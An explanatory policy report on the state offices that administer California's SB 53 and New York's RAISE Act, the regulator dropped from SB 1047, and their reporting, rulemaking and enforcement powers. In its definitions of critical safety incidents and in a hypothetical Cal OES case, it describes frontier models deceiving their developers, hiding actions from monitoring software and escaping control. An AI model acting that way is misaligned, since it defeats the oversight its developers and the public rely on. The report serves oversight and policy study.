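# State agencies that administer California's and New York's frontier AI safety laws

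## What the two states' laws require and which body does what

Laws in California and New York require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious safety incidents to a state office. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks they see in using their own models internally. In California, the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. In New York, from January 1, 2027, they will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. California lawmakers also considered creating a regulator devoted to AI, the Frontier Model Division, but cut it from a 2024 bill, which the governor then vetoed.

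What comes of a report depends on the legal powers, staff and budget of the office that receives it. If a disaster agency or a bank supervisor learns that a model has been deceiving its developer, it needs the legal authority to ask for more information, someone who can tell a plausible answer from an evasive one, and the money to keep that person on staff or pay for outside testing.

### How the laws followed one another

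The sequence runs over a little more than two years:

- September 2024: California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the legislature had passed in August.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act).
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It takes effect in January 2026.
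- December 19, 2025: New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, after lawmakers agree to rewrite it.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs the rewritten version.
- January 1, 2027: the RAISE Act takes effect.

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI safety law. It built on recommendations published in June 2025 by a group of AI researchers that Newsom convened in 2024, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The law relies mainly on disclosure. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) give the aim as "to create more transparency" and add that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

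New York then copied much of California's text. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul first offered the RAISE Act's sponsors a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, and that lawmakers negotiated some stronger measures back in. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened a veto if they refused. They settled on a chapter amendment, a common arrangement in New York in which the governor signs the bill as passed and the legislature follows with a second bill containing the agreed changes. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul justified the changes by saying that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the amendment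 as twin bills, the New York Legislature's *A. 9449* and *S. 8828*, and Hochul signed the Senate version.

The rewrite cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025). It kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and created a new office to receive the reports. The two states therefore require nearly the same information from developers but assign very different bodies to receive it.

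### Which companies and which risks

New York's law borrows California's definitions. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be used for a wide range of tasks. It is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts toward that total, including any that a developer applies to an existing model.

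A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun a training run meant to cross the threshold. A developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must publish safety frameworks and submit summaries of internal risk. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities.

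Both acts are about catastrophic risk, which they define by the size of the harm and by its cause. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The harm must come from a single incident and reach more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer's model must contribute materially to it in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
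- by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm of any size that results from information people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

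A frontier AI framework is the document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. California's law requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one.

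Neither act sets a level of safety that a model must reach. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A large developer must follow the framework it has published, so one with a vague or modest framework has little to violate. A state official who thinks the framework is inadequate cannot point to a statutory standard that it fails.

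Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model they release. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Like the frameworks, these reports go on the developer's website, where both the state and the public can read them.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The incident reports are different, because they bring the state information that may exist nowhere in public. A critical safety incident is any one of four events:

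1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke the behavior, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

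Both laws use the same operative wording for reportable incidents, and it is narrower than the everyday sense of a serious incident. Under the provision on weights, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable if it has not yet hurt anyone. A model's escape from control is also not reportable if it causes only financial damage, unless the damage is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Deception by the model is the only event that a developer must report before any harm has occurred, and the developer has to judge whether the deception materially raised catastrophic risk. Neither statute includes a method for measuring that increase.

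California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report dangers at frontier developers, has a second, slightly wider definition of these incidents. It includes tampering with or stealing a model's weights even if this leads only to property damage, and the model can be any foundation model. An employee whose job covers such incidents can therefore be responsible for events that the company does not have to report to Cal OES. New York's act has no whistleblower protections, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in its comparison of the two laws.

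### What developers must send, and by when

Both acts require the state's incident reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports. In California, all reports go through an online portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, under the name of the agency's cybersecurity center.

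California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a passage of Hochul's December memorandum that mentioned only the determination. Without the added reasonable-belief trigger, a company could postpone its deadline by keeping an internal inquiry open. California's "discovering" arguably leaves more room for such delay.

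Both laws give a developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, instead of the usual 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The report must go to an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. It need not go to Cal OES or DIGIT, so the office that administers the law may learn of an emergency later than the police do. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets the New York law as still requiring the 72-hour report to DIGIT as well.

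The other regular filing is the internal-use summary. Large frontier developers often run their newest models inside the company, where outsiders cannot see them, and both states require a summary of any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk, normally every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, while in New York it needs DIGIT's agreement. Neither act specifies a summary's length or level of detail. Both exempt the summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, so for the most part only the receiving office can judge their quality.

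Unlike California, New York bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names the developer's owners and gives the office people to contact. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change, and must pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and the first registrations are due by January 1.

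### Four jobs, and who holds them

A state that wants to supervise AI developers has to assign responsibility for receiving their reports, writing the detailed rules, investigating when a report looks wrong or fails to arrive, and imposing penalties. One agency can do all of this, but California and New York have each divided the work among different bodies, and in different ways.

| Job | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
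|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Making rules | Cal OES, but only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's | DIGIT, for the whole act |
| Investigating | The act names no investigator; the attorney general must build any case | The act names no investigator; the attorney general has a new AI unit |
| Penalizing | Attorney general, by lawsuit: up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, by lawsuit: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT, after a hearing: $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus any unpaid assessment |

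The two states differ most in rulemaking. New York's DIGIT can write regulations to carry out the act and consider new reporting requirements, while Cal OES has to work with the statute as it stands. If California's definitions fall behind the technology, the state's Department of Technology can recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can enact them.

Newsom has started to go beyond SB 53. In September 2026 he signed a law on certifying independent organizations to review AI models for safety risks. He also ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On November 18 his office announced next steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

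Both statutes are vaguest about investigation. Each requires the office that receives developers' incident reports to review them, but neither expressly grants the power to demand documents, question staff or inspect a model. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and support investigations across her office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

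The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. A large frontier developer has by definition more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so California's maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeat violation is less than 0.6 percent. Several violations could add up to more. DIGIT's daily penalty would take 1,000 days to reach $1 million. The attorney general's penalties in both states apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law in California, and from January in New York, but neither act provides a fine for it.

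## The regulator California proposed and dropped in 2024

For six months in 2024, California's main AI safety bill proposed a regulator solely to oversee frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, on February 7, and the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. It would have required much more of developers than SB 53 later did. Under the summer version, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack or from a model acting with little human oversight, or something of similar gravity.

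The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold SB 53 later used. By June, it covered new models only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Terms such as "unreasonable risk" left much open to interpretation, and a new Frontier Model Division was to fill in the detail. Over the summer, lawmakers relocated the proposed division, made it answer to a board, and then removed it from the bill.

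### A division in the Department of Technology

As introduced, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* placed the Division in the state's Department of Technology, which approves and oversees state government's own technology projects. Developers would have filed nearly everything there. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, the Division would have received their safety certifications, their safety protocols and, within 72 hours, their reports of safety incidents. Its other duties were to:

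- review the certifications each year and advise the attorney general on possible violations;
- issue safety guidance and standards, and accredit outside firms to check developers against them;
- publish the incident reports in anonymized form;
- run confidential forums where developers could compare their methods of managing risk without breaking antitrust law;
- advise the legislature on AI bills, and draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom a dangerous model had injured;
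- appoint a committee to advise the governor on when AI might justify declaring a state of emergency.

Developers would have had to follow all "covered guidance", which included the Division's own publications, those of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and industry best practices. The Division could therefore have added to developers' legal duties by publishing a document. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could yet say which practices or standards bodies would count. Committee staff partly agreed, calling the language arguably too vague.

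The Division's enforcement powers would have been much weaker. It could not have fined a company, inspected one or stopped a release, and only the attorney general could have sued. Its one express right to demand records applied to data centers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to keep records on any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and hand them over if the Division or the attorney general asked.

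The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, thought this was too little. It wanted the Division either to audit developers itself or to certify independent firms to do so. "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework," it wrote. The committee's staff suggested that Wiener strengthen the roles of the Division and the attorney general, and warned that oversight of such complex technology might depend on independent audits and more resources for the Division.

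### A division under a five-member board

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. In the Assembly, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the Division more power and then, because of that added power, placed it under a supervisor. The committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), prepared for a hearing on June 18, explains both changes.

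The new power would have let the Division change the compute threshold, starting in 2027. Committee staff argued that 10^26 operations could prove too high or too low. Better data and model designs might make a model trained with a tenth as much computing dangerous, or models at the threshold might prove harmless and the Division would waste time on them while much larger ones came into use. The committee also required outside audits from 2028, by auditors the Division accredited.

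Together these changes meant that the same office would decide which companies the law covered and, through the auditors, how strictly to hold them to it. The committee's answer was a Board of Frontier Models to direct the Division. It also moved the Division out of the Department of Technology and into that department's parent, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). The board would have had five members:

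- one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia, all appointed by the governor and confirmed by the Senate;
- one appointed by the Speaker of the Assembly;
- one appointed by the Senate Rules Committee.

The governor could also appoint an executive officer to run the board, again with Senate confirmation.

The committee limited the Division's discretion over the threshold as well. Any change had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and had to target the models posing the greatest risk. Only the legislature could change the $100 million cost floor. If the Division did not issue a regulation by January 1, 2027, the original numbers would stay in force.

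By July 3, when lawmakers amended the bill again, the Division had already lost some of its authority. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required developers only to "consider" the Division's guidance. The Division would no longer accredit auditors but would advise on how to conduct an audit. It would also have to publish guidance on the kinds of AI event likely to amount to a state of emergency and on what the governor could order in response, but the guidance could not restrict the governor's authority.

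The July version would still have given the Division far more documentation than Cal OES receives under SB 53. Each developer would have had to send its full safety protocol, and any revision within 10 business days. A chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and include an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. From 2028, the developer would also have had to attach its latest audit report.

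The 2024 bill also defined incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. A developer would have had to report any event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm through the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorized use of the model to cause such harm, or behavior by the model that no user had requested. This would have included stolen weights even if nobody had yet been harmed, which SB 53 does not require developers to report.

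### What the Division would have cost

The Division could have charged developers fees, including one for each certification, to cover up to the reasonable cost of running the program. The money would have gone into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, and the Division could have spent it only after the legislature appropriated it. The Division might therefore have run short in a bad budget year even if developers had paid their fees in full.

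The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis of August 7, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), cites a forecast of structural deficits in the tens of billions of dollars over the next several years. GovOps told the committee that the Division and the board together would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. The Senate's fiscal committee, reviewing the earlier version of the bill, had reported only that the Department of Technology expected "significant" costs.

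GovOps did not give a staff number, but another part of the same analysis allows a rough guess. The Department of Technology expected to pay $3.7 million a year for 16 positions, or about $231,000 each, for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill also proposed. At that rate, $5 million to $10 million would pay for about 20 to 40 people, and fewer if part of the money went to consultants. Enforcement would have cost extra, and the committee estimated the Department of Justice's share at between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars a year.

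These sums would have been small for the companies. Wiener expected the bill to apply to "a very small handful" of developers. If five of them had split the whole cost, each would have paid $1 million to $2 million a year, while training a single covered model cost more than $100 million in computing alone.

Hiring looked harder than funding. The Department of Technology told the committee that private employers often paid AI specialists two or three times what the state could, plus bonuses and stock. Its plan for CalCompute budgeted $6 million for consultants in the first year, compared with $508,000 for two temporary staff. The committee expected GovOps to have the same problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee had already cited a figure that nearly 70 percent of people with AI doctorates went into private industry, up from 21 percent two decades earlier. A Division that relied on consultants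 would probably have hired many who had worked, or hoped to work, for the companies it oversaw.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of a dedicated regulator pointed first to the companies' incentives. The Assembly privacy committee opened its analysis with a letter from current and former AI company employees, who wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". If developers were to certify their own safety, someone in government had to be able to scrutinize the certifications. The Division would have collected every developer's protocol, incident reports and audits so that its staff could compare them. That is difficult for a prosecutor who sees a company's documents only once a case is under way.

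Many of the objections were to the bill's requirements, and critics faulted the Division because it would administer them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the certifications that developers would have to submit to the Division under penalty of perjury, saying the certainty required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain" (CalChamber, 2024). The Senate committee's staff thought the industry had partly misread the bill, which let developers train a model under safeguards even if they could not rule out dangerous capabilities.

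The Chamber's coalition also wanted California to let the new U.S. AI Safety Institute finish its work before tying any rules to it. NIST was already working on testing guidelines for large models, and the coalition argued that separate state standards would confuse developers without making anyone much safer. Wiener replied that joint action by the White House and Congress was in doubt. The Senate committee's staff noted that the bill broadly followed President Biden's executive order on AI and commitments that the leading companies had already made. Lawmakers later partly addressed the coalition's concern by requiring the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the institute.

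The coalition's position on the compute threshold arguably helped the case for a regulator. It told the Senate that any fixed number would be obsolete within a year, "requiring the law to change yet again". The obvious remedy is to let an agency update the number, but that also lets officials bring new companies under the law without a vote. The privacy committee's limits on the Division were an attempt to keep the threshold flexible without giving officials too much discretion.

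The Future of Life Institute warned that CalCompute risked regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. CalCompute could accept private donations, probably from the same companies that the bill would regulate. The concern applies at least a little to the Division too, which would have drawn its fees from a few large companies and answered to a board with a seat for the industry. The privacy committee saw the board's mix of seats as a protection, and hoped that several perspectives would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias".

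### August: no division, a larger board

Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener removed the Division after feedback from stakeholders "who worried about excessive institutional overhead". Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and did not name the stakeholders. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quotes Wiener describing the amendments as a whole as a response to "core concerns from industry leaders".

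Calvin listed the Division's three most important responsibilities as adjusting the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. All three went to GovOps. The attorney general's office took over receiving developers' reports, and several other duties were dropped.

| Job | Spring 2024 | July 2024 | Final version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing developers' certifications | Division | Division | Attorney general receives them, renamed statements of compliance |
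| Receiving incident reports | Division | Division | Attorney general |
| Advising the attorney general on violations | Division | Division | No one |
| Issuing safety guidance | Division; developers must follow it | Division; developers must consider it | GovOps, with board approval; developers must consider it |
| Changing the compute threshold | Legislature only | Division, yearly from 2027 | GovOps, with board approval, yearly from 2027 |
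| Regulating auditors | Division accredits them; audits are optional | Division gives advice; audits are compulsory from 2028 | GovOps writes binding rules, with board approval; audits are compulsory from 2026 |
| Advising the governor on AI emergencies | Division's advisory committee | Division's guidance and advisory committee | No one |
| Source of money | Developers' fees | Developers' fees | State General Fund |

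Removing the Division probably would not have saved much. Legislative analysts replaced GovOps's figure of $5 million to $10 million with an "unknown but potentially significant" cost for the board and the regulations. They used the same phrase for the Department of Justice, which now had to maintain and review the developers' statements as well as bring cases. The fees had also been removed, so taxpayers would have paid. Both agencies would still have needed people who understood frontier models, but neither had a dedicated unit for them.

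Some of the changes strengthened oversight. GovOps would have written binding rules for auditors, whom the Division could only advise under the July text. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important could have faced a civil penalty. But the first annual audits, due in 2026, could have come before the rules for conducting them, because GovOps had until January 1, 2027 to issue its first rules.

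The bill would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information. The attorney general could have demanded the full versions, a clearer right to documents than SB 53 provides. The possible fines were also much larger than SB 53's, at up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. But the August amendments allowed those fines only where a violation had caused harm or created an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that filed an incident report late, without causing such harm or risk, would have faced little more than a court order.

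The Board of Frontier Models grew as the body beneath it disappeared. In the bill that the California Legislature passed, it had nine members. The governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation:

- a member of the open-source community;
- a member of the AI industry;
- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- an expert in AI safety;
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

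The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of its choice.

On paper, this board was more expert than the one in the July bill, and it had new rules on independence. Members could not take instructions from anyone, hold a job incompatible with their duties or have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The last rule would have barred anyone holding shares in a covered developer from the industry seat, leaving fewer candidates because much of the relevant experience is in a few companies that pay partly in stock. Members could serve for at most eight consecutive years, and whoever appointed a member could remove them at any time. A governor could therefore remove an appointee over a vote, despite being barred from giving them instructions.

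The board's only stated power was to approve or reject the regulations and guidance that GovOps drafted. Developers would not have reported to it, and it had no authority to investigate them. If a model had begun deceiving its developer, the report would have gone to the attorney general's office, and the bill did not require that office to share it with the board's experts. The Division had linked the people who received the reports with the people who understood the technology, and the August version did not replace it.

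The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, 30–9.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. His message mentioned the board once, describing it as a state entity to oversee the development of large models. He did not object to the board or complain about overhead or cost. The California State Assembly later described the board as a new state agency that would have overseen frontier models. Both descriptions give the board a wider role than the bill's final text did.

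He objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which he wrote could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even basic functions of a large system. He added that any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

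The bill let GovOps change the compute threshold every year but not the $100 million cost floor, so GovOps could not bring in a model that cost less, however dangerous it was. Lawmakers had fixed the floor partly to reassure people who feared an unpredictable regulator, but it left the bill open to the criticism that Newsom then made. Giving the regulator wider discretion might have met his objection, though it would have alarmed the industry more.

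Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and called for safety protocols and "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if it rested on evidence. For that evidence, he pointed to existing bodies: the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks, and state agencies that were analyzing how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure. He did not say who in state government should read developers' safety reports.

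### How SB 53 came to have no new regulator

The group Newsom convened after the veto was the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It published its recommendations as the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. In the findings that open *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California Legislature cites the report and testimony from legislative hearings as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks.

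Wiener also wrote SB 53, but he did not bring back the Division or the board. The new bill left out much of the work a regulator would have done. It does not require annual compliance certifications for officials to review or audits for them to regulate, and it gives no agency the power to change the compute threshold. The remaining work was mostly receiving and reviewing confidential reports, which lawmakers could more easily hand to an existing agency.

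SB 53 at first assigned incident reports to the Department of Justice, much as the last version of SB 1047 had. According to a California Legislature analysis from before the September 2025 amendments, the department would have reviewed the reports with eight positions, at about $2 million a year. That is less than half of GovOps's lowest estimate for the Division and its board, but it would have paid for staff hired to read the reports, in the same department that would bring any lawsuit. The version Newsom signed later that month sent the reports to Cal OES instead and left the attorney general only enforcement. New York's DIGIT would be the first state office with frontier AI reports as a central duty.

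## What California's emergency office may do with a report

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and handles much of the state's homeland security work. It also leads the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which hosts the portal for AI reports. The center's job under state law is to make damaging cyber incidents in California rarer and less severe. Sixteen named organizations have representatives there, including the attorney general's office, the Highway Patrol, the University of California and the FBI. The center's Cyber Incident Response Team leads the state's response to cyber threats and helps the police investigate cybercrime.

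Some SB 53 incidents fit this work well. The center already works with the agencies that would respond if hackers altered a model's weights and someone was hurt as a result, or if a model carried out a cyberattack on its own. It is a less obvious place to send a report that a model deceived its developer or helped someone make a pathogen.

### How the reports moved to Cal OES

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 originally sent the reports to the attorney general, and the July 8 version would also have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The September 2 version still sent the reports to the attorney general, but the September 5 version put Cal OES in charge of them. It also replaced the power to update the definition with a duty for the Department of Technology to advise the legislature.

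The Assembly's privacy committee approved the new version 12–1 on September 11. Nobody at the hearing explained why Cal OES was the right agency, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties.

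California's attorney general is independently elected, while Cal OES is part of the governor's office. The change therefore gave the governor's administration control of the reports. It also means that the officials who read the reports are not the ones who can sue.

Lawmakers also reduced what developers must report. The July version would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any deception by a model outside a test, even if it did not raise catastrophic risk. It would also have required them to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Under the final law, they instead send the state a confidential summary of those assessments.

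The July committee had added independent audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed those too. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written when the bill still sent incident reports to the attorney general, argued that without audits the bill relied more on trust than on verification, and would depend on whistleblowers and whatever incident reports the attorney general received. Under the final law, the attorney general receives incident reports only if Cal OES passes them on.

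### What arrives through the portal

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code sets out Cal OES's duties. It requires one channel for incident reports and a separate, confidential one for internal-use summaries. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a single portal for both.

The law requires only a "short and plain statement" of the incident, although the California State Assembly analysis of the September version said that a report would include a "detailed description". The developer does not have to name the model, attach records, or explain what it has done to prevent a repeat.

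A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report but does not have to. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The option to amend partly addresses that objection. But because amending is optional, the state may never receive a company's final conclusions about an incident.

The internal-use summaries have a similar weakness. Section 22757.12(d) requires a large developer to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not specify how often the developer must assess that risk or what an assessment must cover. If the developer's framework calls for few assessments, the summaries Cal OES receives will cover few.

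The Assembly analysis explained why reports of imminent danger go to the police or another authority first. If a developer found that its model had helped create a bioweapon, law enforcement could respond faster than Cal OES. The developer would still have to report to Cal OES within the usual 15 days.

### What Cal OES must do, and what it may do

Cal OES's duties depend on who sent the document and what kind it is.

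| | Incident report from a developer | Incident report from the public | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must Cal OES review it? | Yes | No, but it may | The section does not say |
| May Cal OES pass it on? | Yes, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies | Yes, to the same recipients | The section gives no express permission |
| Does it count toward the annual report? | Yes, once reviewed | Only if reviewed | No |
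| Can the public obtain it through a records request? | No | No express exception to the exemption | No |

The law does not define "review", set a deadline for finishing a review, give a test for deciding which incidents are serious, or require a reply to the person who filed the report. An official could therefore arguably comply by reading a developer's report and taking no further action.

A practical reason to treat public reports differently is that anyone can use the portal, and many people who do will probably describe events far outside the legal definition. If Cal OES had to review every complaint about a chatbot, it could have less time for developers' reports. But a member of the public may be the only person to report an incident that a developer has missed or concealed. Cal OES can lawfully leave that report unread, and it would then not appear in the annual figures.

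Internal-use summaries may be the state's best early warning, but the section does not require anyone to read them. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a "specific need to know" and protect the documents from intruders. The sharing provision covers incident and whistleblower reports but does not mention the summaries.

This could matter if a summary described a serious and growing risk and Cal OES staff wanted to show it to the attorney general or the governor. Staff could argue that an official in another agency has a need to know, but a cautious lawyer could point out that the legislature listed the documents they may share and did not include these summaries.

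Cal OES may send an incident report to the attorney general, whose office counts as a state agency, but the section does not require it to. The attorney general's place in Cal-CSIC may make informal contact easier. Whoever passes on a report must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

A whistleblower protected by SB 53 can instead report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The attorney general could therefore have an employee's account of an incident while Cal OES has the company's. Either office may share what it has, but no provision requires them to compare the two accounts.

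### What Cal OES cannot do

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary on the act, says the act suddenly made Cal OES "an important governing body for frontier AI". The agency is important because it may have information that no other part of government has, but the act gives it much less power than "governing body" suggests.

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, and concludes that this has materially raised catastrophic risk. Two weeks later, the developer files a three-sentence report. A Cal OES official wants to know whether the company is still running the model and asks to see the logs.

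A Cal OES official can ask a company about its report, but section 22757.13 does not require the company to answer. The section also does not let the official enter the company's offices, test the model or interview the engineers. Cal OES could add questions to its form, because the items the law lists are a minimum. It is unclear whether a developer that left the added questions blank would break the law.

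Cal OES might have a stronger power under a law other than SB 53. California's general law on state departments lets a department head investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction and issue subpoenas. The attorney general can use that law. It is uncertain whether the director of Cal OES could use it to follow up an AI incident report, and SB 53 does not settle the question.

The evidence might also be gone by the time anyone asked for it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53 has a five-year retention rule, but it covers only the passages developers redact from documents they publish, not incident logs.

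Cal OES cannot fine the company in this example or order it to change or stop using the model. The attorney general could seek a fine, but only for a violation. If the company reported on time, told the truth and followed its own framework, it has complied with SB 53, however alarming the incident. Under the act, the official can at most warn the governor, the legislature or another agency that has powers of its own.

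SB 53 also bars frontier developers from materially misleading anyone about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. The ban does not cover a statement that was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. But Cal OES would have trouble spotting a false statement without access to the company's records, so a case would probably begin with an employee who came forward.

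Cal OES also cannot fix these gaps by regulation, because it may make rules only to accept equivalent federal ones. It cannot widen the definition of an incident, require follow-up reports or set a minimum length for the summaries. It could publish advice on all three, but developers would be free to ignore advice that went beyond the law.

On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models. The Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting Cal OES and a group of outside experts. These proposals have not changed Cal OES's powers under SB 53.

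### Who gets to see the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot use that act to obtain them. The exemption does not mention Cal OES's own notes and correspondence about the reports, though other exemptions might cover those.

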